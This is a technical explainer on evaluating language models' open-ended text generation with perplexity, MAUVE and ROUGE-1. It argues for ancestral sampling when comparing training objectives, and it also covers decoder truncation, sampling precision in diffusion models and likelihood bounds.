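# Evaluating open-ended text generation with perplexity, MAUVE and ROUGE-1 under ancestral sampling

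## The task, the two distributions and the common decoders

Open-ended text generation is the task of continuing a short passage when many different continuations would be acceptable. To evaluate a language model on this task, researchers give it the openings of human-written texts and compare its continuations with human writing. They commonly report three scores. Perplexity reflects how much probability a model gives to a text, MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones, and ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words between a generated text and the human original.

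Most people who run this test want to know whether a new training method works, so they often generate text by ancestral sampling, which draws each word from the model's unmodified probabilities. Researchers developed the protocol between 2021 and 2023 on models roughly the size of GPT-2. They have since applied it to diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a passage at once instead of producing it from left to right.

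### Tokens, prefixes and continuations

A language model works on tokens: the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks that make up a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, an autoregressive model such as GPT-2 outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

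Q(x) = Q(x₁) · Q(x₂ | x₁) · … · Q(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Suppose a text begins "The ferry left the harbour at" and the vocabulary has only five tokens. The model gives "dawn" a probability of 0.5, "noon" 0.2, "six" 0.15, "night" 0.1 and "purple" 0.05. If the token after "dawn" has a probability of 0.2, the two tokens together have a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The prefix is the opening tokens taken from the human text, and the continuation is the tokens the model generates. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) contrast this task with directed generation, such as translation or summarization, where the input determines most of what the output must contain. A prefix constrains the output far less. In *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out that the usual method of comparing an output with one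 human answer fails here because several outputs can be correct.

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example whose prefix comes from a news report. In the prefix, Hillary Clinton returns to the campaign trail on a Thursday afternoon after some sick days. The reporter went on to describe her new intro music and what she told the crowd. GPT-2, after standard training on Wikipedia articles, generated a continuation that placed her in Arkansas and added that "she took a wide laugh". Arkansas fits the prefix, even though the reporter wrote nothing of the kind. Hardly any English speaker would write "took a wide laugh".

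### The human distribution and the model distribution

No single continuation is correct, so the evaluation compares a human distribution, P, with a model distribution, Q. It assumes that human texts of a given kind are random draws from P. The trained model defines Q through the product formula. P has no known formula, and both distributions cover too many texts to list. Even with only five tokens to choose from at each step, there are about 8 × 10⁵⁵ possible continuations of 80 tokens. In practice, researchers have a few hundred or a few thousand samples from each distribution.

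A model can err by putting probability on texts that people would not write, or by putting too little on texts that they do write. A reader can spot the first error in a single sample. The second is visible only across a set of samples, since every text may be fine while some kinds of human text are missing. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *MIXCE* that a model could generate the same few high-quality texts every time and still get high ratings from human judges.

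Papers on training methods use Q for the trained model alone, while Pillutla and colleagues use it for the model together with the decoder, the rule that turns next-token probabilities into text. Under ancestral sampling, the two uses mean the same thing.

### Five decoders on one vocabulary

Ancestral sampling draws a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the continuation reaches its length limit or the model produces an end-of-text token. In the ferry example, it picks "purple" one time in twenty. Zhang and colleagues call the method unbiased sampling and treat "pure sampling" as another name for it.

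Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "dawn" every time. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations while it looks for one with a high overall probability. Neither method suits open-ended text. When Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university.

Temperature reshapes the whole distribution. The decoder divides the model's raw scores by the temperature τ before converting them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At τ = 0.5, the five probabilities are squared, giving 0.25, 0.04, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025. These sum to 0.325, so the probability of "dawn" rises to 0.25 / 0.325, or about 0.77. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution instead.

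Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, does the same with the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.8, the probabilities of "dawn" and "noon" sum to only 0.7, so the decoder also keeps "six", which brings the sum to 0.85. Dividing the three probabilities by 0.85 gives about 0.59, 0.24 and 0.18.

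| Decoder | dawn | noon | six | night | purple | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.33 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 1.54 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

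The last column gives the entropy in nats, −Σ q ln q, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The maximum for five tokens is ln 5, or about 1.61, when all five are equally likely.

Holtzman and colleagues designed nucleus sampling to fix a weakness of top-k. In some contexts dozens of tokens are reasonable, and in others only one or two are, so no single k fits both. If the model gave "dawn" a probability of 0.9, nucleus sampling at p = 0.8 would keep only that token. If all five tokens had a probability of 0.2, it would keep four. Top-k with k = 2 would keep two tokens in both cases.

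Truncation has such a large effect because small errors add up over a long text. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains that the softmax, the function that produces the probabilities, never outputs exactly zero, so every unsuitable token keeps some chance of selection. If each step carried a 5 percent chance of a token like "purple", only about 1.7 percent of 80-token continuations would contain none. An odd token also makes later errors more likely, because the model was trained on human prefixes and must now continue a passage unlike them. Pillutla and colleagues say that this makes the gap between sampled text and human text grow with length.

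### Cross-entropy and the two KL divergences

To compare P with Q on the ferry example, suppose that people would continue the sentence with "dawn" 40 percent of the time, "noon" 30, "six" 20, "night" 9 and "purple" 1. The entropy of P is then 1.3124 nats. This measures the uncertainty in human writing itself, which would remain even with a perfect model.

The cross-entropy of the model on human text is −Σ P(x) ln Q(x), the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens people choose. Here it is 1.3767. Its exponential, about 3.96, is the perplexity. Subtracting the entropy of P leaves 0.0643, which is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

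KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), averages over the tokens the model produces and measures how likely people are to produce them. The reverse cross-entropy, −Σ Q(x) ln P(x), is 1.4114, and subtracting the entropy of Q, 1.3331, gives a divergence of 0.0783.

The two divergences are close in this case, but they are sensitive to different errors. If people never wrote "purple" and its 1 percent went to "night", the forward divergence would rise only to about 0.09, but the reverse divergence would become infinite because the model would still produce a token that people never write. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.8 would then remove "purple" from the model's output and lower the reverse divergence to about 0.15. It would also remove "night", which people write 10 percent of the time in this version, so the forward divergence would become infinite.

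### What MLE rewards and what its rivals change

Maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), the standard training objective, raises the probability of the texts in the training set. This is equivalent to lowering the forward cross-entropy and, because the entropy of P does not depend on the model, the forward KL divergence. The objective penalizes a model heavily for giving a human text very low probability, but only lightly for spreading some probability over texts nobody would write.

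Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) illustrate the consequence in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* by fitting a single bell curve to data with one large peak and one small one. The fit that minimizes forward KL is wide and flat, so it covers both peaks but puts considerable probability on the empty region between them. They attribute this to MLE scaling the update for each training text by the reciprocal of the probability the model gives it. A corrupted text with very low probability can therefore change the model a lot.

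Three alternatives to plain MLE supply most of the published examples of the protocol:

- TaiLr, the method of Ji and colleagues, multiplies the loss on each training token by a weight that shrinks when the model gives that token a low probability, so that noisy examples count for less.
- MixCE, from Zhang and colleagues, combines the forward cross-entropy with an approximation of the reverse one, which gives extra weight to training tokens that the model already considers likely.
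- EMO, which Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *EMO*, introduced, adds to the MLE loss an upper bound on the earth mover's distance, a cost that grows as the model puts probability on tokens whose learned vectors differ from that of the true next token.

All three objectives change only the training loss. The network and the decoder stay the same, so a researcher can train one copy of GPT-2 with each objective and compare the text the copies generate.

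### The steps of the protocol

1. **Train.** Start from one pretrained model and fine-tune a separate copy with each objective on the same human texts. Ren and colleagues trained GPT-2 and OPT-125M, a model of similar size, for three passes over each dataset and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out validation text.
2. **Cut prefixes.** Take human texts outside the training set and keep the first tokens of each. Zhang and colleagues kept 50 tokens; Cen and colleagues kept 20 or 35, depending on the dataset.
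3. **Sample.** Let each model continue every prefix by ancestral sampling up to a set length, which was 80 tokens for Cen and colleagues and at most 512 for Zhang and colleagues.
4. **Score.** Compute MAUVE between the generated texts and the human ones as two sets. Compute ROUGE-1 between each continuation and the human continuation of the same prefix, then average. Test-set perplexity needs no generated text, since it comes from the model's probabilities on held-out human text. Generative perplexity reverses the arrangement: a separate scoring model computes the perplexity of the generated text.
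5. **Repeat.** Generate continuations for all the prefixes again with a new random seed and average the scores. One such pass is a run. Ren and colleagues averaged five runs and aggregated the results over three seeds.

Few papers report every score. Ren et al. and Zhang et al. both use MAUVE as their primary score, and the other scores show which kind of error has changed.

### Who uses the protocol today

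Of current work, the May 2026 paper by Cen and colleagues follows the EMO setup most closely, with MAUVE and ROUGE-1 as its scores. They test a method that inserts synonyms into the prefix at random during both training and generation, and compare it with MLE, MixCE, EMO and total variation training. Their largest model is GPT-Neo-1.3B, so this line of work still uses very small models by 2026 standards.

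Diffusion researchers have borrowed parts of the protocol and changed others. *TextLDM* (2026) keeps the prefix and reports both ROUGE-1 and MAUVE against GPT-2 on four datasets. But it cuts each text at a random point between 40 and 60 percent of its length, which gives the model far more context than 20 or 50 tokens do. *Binary Discrete Diffusion* (2026) generates whole texts without a prefix. Its outputs therefore have no matching human texts, which ROUGE-1 requires, and the paper relies on MAUVE, which it plots against the entropy of the generated tokens.

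The decoder varies as well. *E-MoE* (2026) samples without truncation so that entropy remains a meaningful measure of diversity, and reports entropy, generative perplexity and MAUVE. *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers* (2026) reports the same three metrics under nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. A MAUVE score from the second paper therefore describes the model with that decoder setting, and comparing it with a score from ancestral sampling does not compare the trained models alone.

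## Why judge a learned distribution by ancestral sampling

A comparison of two training objectives depends on samples, and the decoder determines which distribution those samples come from. Only ancestral sampling draws them from the learned distribution Q.

### What "unbiased" means

Let f(x) be any number that a researcher can compute from a continuation x, such as its length, its ROUGE-1 score, or 1 if it contains an invented word and 0 if it does not. The model's average for f is a sum over all possible continuations:

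E_Q[f] = Σ Q(x) f(x)

Ancestral sampling draws from the same conditional probabilities that define Q, so it produces each continuation x with probability exactly Q(x). The average of f over N samples is therefore an unbiased estimate of E_Q[f] for any N. A single run's estimate can be too high or too low, but the errors average to zero over many runs and shrink as N grows.

Any other decoder samples from an altered version of Q, called Q_D, so its samples give an unbiased estimate of the average of f under Q_D. Drawing more samples doesn't bring that estimate closer to E_Q[f]. In the ferry example, the model gives "purple" a probability of 5 percent. The word will appear in about 5 percent of ancestral samples but in no nucleus samples at p = 0.8, however many the researcher draws.

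An altered distribution can also hide a difference between two models. Suppose a second ferry model gives "dawn", "noon" and "six" the same probabilities as the first, but gives "night" 0.02 and "purple" 0.13. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.8 keeps the same three tokens with the same probabilities for both models, so their scores would differ only by chance. Under ancestral sampling, the second model writes "purple" 2.6 times as often as the first. If a new training objective turned the second model into the first, scores under nucleus sampling would not show the improvement.

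Samples can be unbiased with respect to Q and still be poor text. If a model puts much of its probability on nonsense, many of its samples will be nonsense. The guarantee of unbiasedness also applies only to averages, such as mean ROUGE-1. MAUVE is computed from a whole set of texts, so it can be systematically off in a small sample even when every text comes from Q.

### The argument in machine translation

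Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, made this case about neural machine translation. Researchers usually judged a translation model by beam search, which looks for the model's most probable translation. They had found that beam search produced translations that were too short and that the most probable translation was often an empty string, and many blamed the model or MLE. Eikema and Aziz replied that the most probable translation can itself be a very rare outcome, so its faults reveal little about the distribution as a whole.

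To test this, they trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, in both directions. On sentences held out from training, they compared human translations, ancestral samples and beam search outputs by length, word choice and word order. The samples matched the human translations reasonably well in most cases. Beam search outputs were usually shorter, and on nearly every measure they were the furthest from the training data. For 7 to 29 percent of the held-out sentences, depending on the language pair, at least one of 1,000 samples was empty, but those sentences had only about 1.2 empty samples on average. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the search method was at least partly responsible for faults that others had attributed to the model.

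The same experiments show that ancestral sampling is a poor way to produce a translation for someone to read. On METEOR, a measure of similarity to a human translation, single samples averaged 25.9 on the held-out sentences, while beam search averaged 29.4. The gap was wider on separate test sets, where the averages were 22.4 and 28.6. Eikema and Aziz expected this, since ancestral sampling explores a distribution without selecting for quality. When they drew 30 samples and chose the one most similar on average to the whole set, the scores rose to 30.2 and 28.8, slightly above beam search.

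Zhang and colleagues applied the argument to open-ended generation when they tested MixCE, and Ren and colleagues cite it in the EMO paper as the reason for their choice of decoder. The mathematics applies unchanged, but the finding that samples look much like human text may not hold for open-ended generation, because a source sentence restricts a translation far more than a short prefix restricts a news story.

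### The unreliable tail

Holtzman and colleagues supplied the main evidence against ancestral sampling in open-ended generation. They argue that a language model has an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that each get a low probability but together get too much. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large and measured their perplexity under the same model. Human text scored 12.38, nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 scored 13.13, and ancestral sampling scored 22.73. One ancestral sample, a story about stranded whales, mentioned the migration of an animal called the "umidauda".

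An evaluation using human ratings gave a similar result. Holtzman and colleagues used HUSE, which measures how hard it is to tell machine text from human text given the model's probabilities and people's ratings of how typical each text seems. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and ancestral sampling 0.67. Truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero, which at first pushed the HUSE score for nucleus sampling close to zero, so the researchers mixed in some of the untruncated distribution before computing it.

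Even faults much rarer than "purple" in the ferry example compound over a long text. If ε is the chance that the next token is bad when all the tokens before it are fine, the chance that a continuation of T tokens has no bad token is (1 − ε)^T. When ε is 1 percent, only about 37 percent of 100-token continuations have no bad token.

| Chance of a bad token | Clean at 100 tokens | Clean at 200 tokens | Clean at 512 tokens |
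|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 37% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 82% | 60% |

A model can therefore choose 99 percent of its tokens well and still spoil most of its passages. On this view, a score from ancestral samples mostly measures the tail of the model's distribution and is weak evidence of how well the model has learned to write.

Cutting the tail also has theoretical support. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson et al. (2023) prove that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. They also point to the softmax bottleneck, a known source of model error that limits which distributions a model's output layer can represent. If the architecture causes some of the errors in the tail, ancestral sampling penalizes a training method for errors that no objective could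 remove.

The tail is part of what the model learned. Two copies of GPT-2 have the same output layer, so if they are trained on the same data with different objectives and one ends up with a cleaner tail, the objective is probably the reason. Zhang and colleagues call truncation and similar methods "post-hoc fixes" and ask how to train a model that does not need them. Truncating before the comparison would discard the tail they set out to improve. In the table, lowering the error rate from 1 to 0.5 percent raises the share of clean 100-token continuations from 37 to 61 percent, but a decoder that removed every bad token would bring both models to 100 percent.

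Truncation also distorts word frequencies. Holtzman and colleagues found that ancestral samples came closer to human word frequencies than the output of any other decoder they compared, although the samples slightly overused rare words.

Ancestral sampling is a reasonable way to test the learned distribution, but a better result under it does not show that readers would notice the improvement in practice. MixCE's advantage over MLE largely disappeared when Zhang and colleagues tuned nucleus sampling for each model.

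### Checking that sampling is ancestral

Ancestral sampling requires a temperature of 1 and no truncation. Software defaults can truncate the distribution without the user noticing. Version 4 of Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library, applies top-k sampling with k = 50 unless the user or the model's saved settings override it. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so this default discards 99.9 percent of them at every step. Setting top-k to 0 and top-p to 1 turns off both forms of truncation. Repetition penalties, minimum lengths and lists of banned words also alter the distribution, and a downloaded model may come with its own temperature or top-p setting.

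A simple test catches most of these problems. It compares the model's next-token probabilities for one prefix with 10,000 next tokens drawn for that prefix by the generation code. If the tokens outside the top 50 have a total probability of 12 percent, about 1,200 of the draws should be such tokens, give or take 65. If none are, a top-k filter is still on.

A report should also give the length cap, the treatment of the end-of-text token and the average length of the continuations. Capping continuations at 80 tokens still gives an exact sample of the first 80 tokens under Q, but blocking the end-of-text token alters Q because its probability goes to other tokens. Zhang and colleagues let their models stop at any point before a 512-token cap and found that differences in length could affect MAUVE.

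Numerical precision also matters, but mainly for diffusion models. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found no notable problem with 32-bit sampling when a model generates one token at a time, as GPT-2 does.

### 32-bit sampling in masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model starts with every position hidden behind a mask and fills the positions in over many steps. At each step, every masked position draws an outcome: it either stays masked or becomes one of the tokens in the vocabulary. Programs often make this draw with the Gumbel-max trick. For each outcome i with probability πᵢ, the program draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and computes

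gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

It then picks the outcome with the largest value of ln πᵢ + gᵢ. With exact arithmetic, each outcome wins with probability πᵢ.

Computers store uᵢ with limited precision. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so gᵢ cannot exceed 16.64. With 64-bit numbers the limit is 36.74. A rare outcome needs a very large gᵢ to be selected, so 32-bit sampling selects it less often than it should. Zheng and colleagues prove that this favors more probable outcomes over less probable ones, much as lowering the temperature does.

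Suppose generation takes 1,024 equal steps and the model gives some token a probability of 1 in 100,000 at a masked position. In the first step, the position has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being unmasked, so its chance of becoming this particular token is about 1 in 100 million, which has a logarithm of −18.4. Adding the largest possible gᵢ brings the total to only −1.8, and the outcome "stay masked" almost always has a higher total. With more steps, the chance per step is smaller, so more tokens fall below the limit.

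The limit also changes the order in which positions fill in, because some are now more likely than others to lose their mask at a given step. Zheng and colleagues think this change accounts for most of the lost diversity. It also explains why the problem nearly vanishes when a sampler fills one randomly chosen position at a time.

In their experiment with 2,048 steps, generative perplexity was 31.24 with 32-bit sampling and 126.11 with 64-bit sampling. When they kept 64-bit numbers but imposed the 32-bit limit, perplexity fell to 28.64, so the limit caused the low scores. The text with low scores was also less varied. Entropy, which here measures how evenly each text spreads over different tokens, was 5.17 with 32-bit sampling and 5.66 with 64-bit sampling. At 50,000 steps, one model produced passages that consisted largely of the word "lane".

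Earlier papers had reported that masked diffusion models beat autoregressive ones on generative perplexity. After correcting the sampling, Zheng and colleagues found a perplexity of around 100 for the diffusion models and below 40 for comparable autoregressive models.

Two later papers confirm the effect. *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (2025) tests a hybrid diffusion model at both precisions. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) does the same with the public version of MDLM, a widely used masked diffusion model.

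| Model | Steps | Generative perplexity, 32-bit | Generative perplexity, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model | 64 | 75.6 | 100.1 |
| Hybrid model | 1,024 | 40.5 | 85.0 |
| Hybrid model | 8,192 | 24.1 | 83.2 |
| MDLM | 16 | 338.7 | 357.6 |
| MDLM | 1,024 | 42.5 | 107.1 |

Sampling precision can change how models rank. In *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation*, the best two models score 39.53 and 40.48 under 32-bit sampling, but 89.05 and 85.01 under 64-bit sampling, which reverses their order. *Consistent Diffusion Language Models* (2026), however, reports the same overall trends at both precisions.

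Many diffusion papers now use 64-bit sampling, but this alone does not make their samples ancestral. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) and *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) combine it with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, and *Block Diffusion* (2025) also uses nucleus sampling. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 64-bit sampling for the diffusion models but raises the temperature until the entropy of the generated text matches that of the diffusion models' text. Readers therefore need to check precision, temperature and truncation separately.

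### Matching the decoder to the claim

Deployed systems rarely use ancestral sampling. Most lower the temperature, truncate the distribution or do both, so a score from ancestral samples doesn't describe the text their users see. Amin and colleagues argue that researchers should compare trained models together with well-tuned samplers. When they ran MDLM at a temperature of 0.9 with 32-bit sampling, it reached a generative perplexity of 41.3 in 64 steps. At temperature 1 with 64-bit sampling, the same model scored worse, at 107.1, even with 1,024 steps.

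Lower perplexity might only have reflected more repetitive text, so five language models also judged the outputs. All five rated the sharper sampler's text higher in quality at each of four step counts, and the main judge also rated its content as more varied.

Their results are also evidence against using temperature 1 to compare training runs. They compared two versions of the same model, one trained for 20,800 steps and the other for 915,000. The longer-trained version predicted held-out text better, but when both generated text in only four sampling steps at temperature 1, the longer-trained version's generative perplexity was 1.4 times as high as the other's.

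This happens because a diffusion model with few steps must fill in many positions at once. Suppose the next two tokens should be "New York" 60 percent of the time and "Los Angeles" 40 percent. A model that has learned these probabilities exactly, but fills both positions in the same step, draws the two tokens independently. It will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" 48 percent of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reduces this to 43 percent, but it also cuts "Los Angeles" from 16 percent to about 9, further below the correct 40.

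Such samples do not follow the distribution the model has learned, even at temperature 1, so the argument for unbiased estimates does not apply to them. When Amin and colleagues used 64 steps or more, the model trained for longer did better. A test of what a diffusion model has learned therefore needs many steps, or a sampler that fills one position at a time, as well as the settings that GPT-2 needs.

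Researchers should use ancestral sampling to test whether a training method improves the learned distribution, and a product's own decoder to test whether the product writes better text. A paper that makes both claims should report both results. If a new model scores better only under ancestral sampling, its advantage is probably in the tail of the distribution, and people who use it with a truncating decoder may see little benefit.

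## Perplexity of human text and perplexity of generated text

Test-set perplexity is computed on human text under the model being tested, while generative perplexity is computed on that model's output under a separate scoring model. Both are the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so they look alike in a table of results, but only test-set perplexity is lowest when the model matches human writing exactly.

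### Test-set perplexity

For a human text of T tokens, test-set perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln Q(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) )

Suppose a human text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The product is 0.002, and its negative natural log is 6.215. The average negative log-probability is therefore 6.215 / 4, or 1.554 nats per token, and the perplexity is e^1.554, or 4.73. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 4.73 tokens.

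Calculating the perplexity of human text requires no generated text, so the result doesn't depend on a random seed or on the choice between ancestral sampling and greedy decoding.

Papers differ in how they average over a test set. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for diffusion models that work with continuous vectors, divides the total negative log-probability by the total number of tokens. *Beyond Masks* (2026) defines perplexity by averaging within each text and then across texts, which gives short texts as much weight as long ones. If a 10-token text averages 4 nats of negative log-probability per token and a 90-token text averages 2, dividing by the total number of tokens gives a perplexity of 9.0, while averaging text by text gives 20.1.

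### Truncation and ε-perplexity

Nucleus sampling truncates the model's distribution, which sets many token probabilities to zero. If we compute perplexity from the truncated probabilities to score the model and the sampling method together, a single human token with zero probability makes the perplexity of the whole test set infinite.

Human text soon includes a token outside the nucleus. Suppose a model is calibrated, meaning that its next-token probabilities match how often people use each token. At p = 0.95, each human token then has at least a 95 percent chance of being in the nucleus, so the chance that every token of a 100-token human text is in the nucleus can be as low as 0.95^100, or 0.6 percent. The nucleus usually holds slightly more than 95 percent of the probability, but even at 97 percent the chance is only about 5 percent. Standard test sets have hundreds of thousands of tokens,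 so their perplexity is almost certain to be infinite.

Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020), in *Sparse Text Generation*, note that earlier papers avoided the problem by generating text from the truncated distribution and reporting the perplexity of the full one. That was no help to them, because they had trained a model that gives many tokens a probability of exactly zero. They proposed ε-perplexity, which adds a small number ε to every probability and rescales:

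ε-PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln [ (q_t + ε) / (1 + ε|V|) ] )

Here q_t is the truncated probability of the human token and |V| is the vocabulary size. In the ferry example, nucleus sampling at p = 0.8 gives "night" a probability of zero. Smoothing with ε = 0.01 raises this to 0.01 / 1.05, or about 0.0095. If a human text continues with "night", that token's negative log-probability is now 4.65 nats, compared with 2.30 under the full distribution.

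The result depends on ε, so Martins and colleagues use the value that gives the lowest score. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium and measured ε-perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Decoder | ε-perplexity |
|---|---|
| Full distribution | 13.29 |
| Temperature 0.95 | 13.65 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 15.51 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 21.90 |
| Greedy | 512.50 |

The penalty is largest for decoders that discard the most human text, but it is a poor guide to the quality of the text that remains. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found in *MAUVE* that GPT-2 XL had an ε-perplexity of 11.4 with ancestral sampling and 13.7 with nucleus sampling, although human raters preferred the nucleus samples. Martins and colleagues acknowledge that ε-perplexity scores a modified version of the truncated distribution, since adding ε gives probability to tokens the actual decoder would never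 produce.

### Tokenizers and context windows

Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer divides the text, because it is computed from the average negative log-likelihood per token. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total negative log-likelihood of 360 nats. One model divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150. Their perplexities are e^3 = 20.1 and e^2.4 = 11.0, though neither predicts the passage better. Dividing the total by the number of characters or bytes instead would give them equal scores.

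Models with whole-word vocabularies often replace any word they lack with a single "unknown" token. Martins and colleagues point out that this makes perplexity comparisons unfair, since one model has to predict the actual word while the other only has to predict "unknown".

Perplexity also depends on where an evaluator cuts the text, because a token is harder to predict with little text before it. Suppose the first 64 tokens after each cut have a loss of 4 nats each and all later tokens have a loss of 3. Cutting the text into windows of 128 tokens gives a perplexity of e^3.5 = 33.1, and windows of 1,024 tokens give e^3.0625 = 21.4. The perplexity of a continuation given its prefix will likewise differ from the perplexity of both together.

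Jiang and colleagues require any comparison of perplexities to use the same test texts, tokenization, context boundaries and scoring rules. Copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned with different objectives already share a tokenizer, so a researcher only has to keep the other three the same.

### Likelihood bounds in diffusion models

GPT-2 produces text in one fixed order, so multiplying its conditional probabilities gives the exact probability of a text. A masked diffusion model can generate the same text by filling in its positions in many different orders. Its probability for the text combines all of these orders, and there are far too many to add up.

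Papers therefore report an upper bound on the negative log-probability. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes the standard calculation, which masks each token of a human text with probability t, measures how well the model predicts the hidden tokens, divides the result by t, and averages over all values of t between 0 and 1. *DUEL* (2026) shows that this equals the average negative log-probability of the text over random token orders. The exact negative log-probability would require averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which never gives a larger number.

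A model can fill in a two-token text in two orders. Suppose model A gives the text a probability of 0.4 when it fills in the left token first and 0.1 when it fills in the right token first, while model B gives it 0.21 in either order.

| | Exact probability | Exact perplexity | Perplexity from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| Model B | 0.21 | 2.18 | 2.18 |

Model A predicts the text better, but model B has the better bound. Jiang and colleagues prove more generally that the same pair of reported bounds is compatible with either model having the higher likelihood. They add that this is not evidence that any particular published ranking is wrong.

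The gap between the bound and the exact value has a multiplicative effect on perplexity, so a gap of 0.1 nats per token raises the reported figure by about 10.5 percent. A researcher can also narrow the gap without changing the model, by drawing several random orders for each text and averaging their probabilities before taking the logarithm. With two orders, model A's reported perplexity falls from 2.24 to 2.11, and more draws bring it closer to 2.00.

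Papers disagree on how far this undermines comparisons within one family of diffusion models. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats perplexity as meaningful within a family, where all models use the same bound, but potentially misleading across families. Jiang and colleagues are stricter, because two models evaluated with the same code can still have different gaps. A large difference in perplexity within a family is probably real, but a difference of a few percent could come from different gaps.

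An upper bound on a diffusion model's perplexity can show that the model has a higher likelihood than an autoregressive model, but not that it has a lower one. If the bound is 20 and the autoregressive model's exact perplexity on the same texts is 22, the diffusion model has the higher likelihood, apart from estimation error. If the bound is 24, either model could have the higher likelihood. *DUEL* gets an exact perplexity by fixing a deterministic rule for choosing the next position, so that each text can be generated in only one order. This perplexity applies to the model with that rule, not to the same model filling in positions at random.

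### Good likelihood with bad samples

Even an exact test-set perplexity does not reveal whether a model writes well. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explain why with an argument about images that applies equally to text. Take a good model Q and a garbage model B, and build a mixture that uses the garbage model 99 percent of the time:

M(x) = 0.01 Q(x) + 0.99 B(x)

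Since B(x) cannot be negative, M(x) is at least 0.01 Q(x). Taking logarithms gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln Q(x) + ln 100

The mixture's log-likelihood on any text is therefore at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, below the good model's. For a 100-token text, that is 0.046 nats per token, which raises perplexity by at most 4.7 percent. If the good model has a perplexity of 20, the mixture has a perplexity below 21, even though about 99 in 100 of its samples are garbage. The bound is weaker for shorter texts, and at 20 tokens it allows an increase of 26 percent.

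A human prefix complicates the argument because, if the mixture applies to the whole text, the prefix indicates which component is in use. Suppose the good model predicts human text at 3 nats per token and the garbage model picks evenly from GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, at 10.8 nats per token. After a 20-token human prefix, the good model's log-likelihood is about 156 nats higher, which far outweighs the initial odds of 99 to 1 against it, so practically every continuation will be good. Theis and colleagues similarly note that such a mixture can still work very well for classification and for filling in missing parts of an image. The mixture produces bad continuations only if the component is sampled after the prefix.

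A small chance of error at every token does the same kind of damage and is easier to imagine in a real model. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being garbage, about 63 percent of 100-token ancestral samples will contain at least one garbage token. The same flaw raises the average loss by at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token, so perplexity rises by at most about 1 percent.

A model can also generate human-like text and have poor perplexity. A model that only recites its memorized training texts gives every other text a probability of zero, so its test-set perplexity is infinite. If a good model generates 1 percent of the texts instead, the mixture's negative log-likelihood is at most 4.6 nats per text higher than the good model's, even though 99 percent of the output is still recited. Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and the appearance of samples are largely independent.

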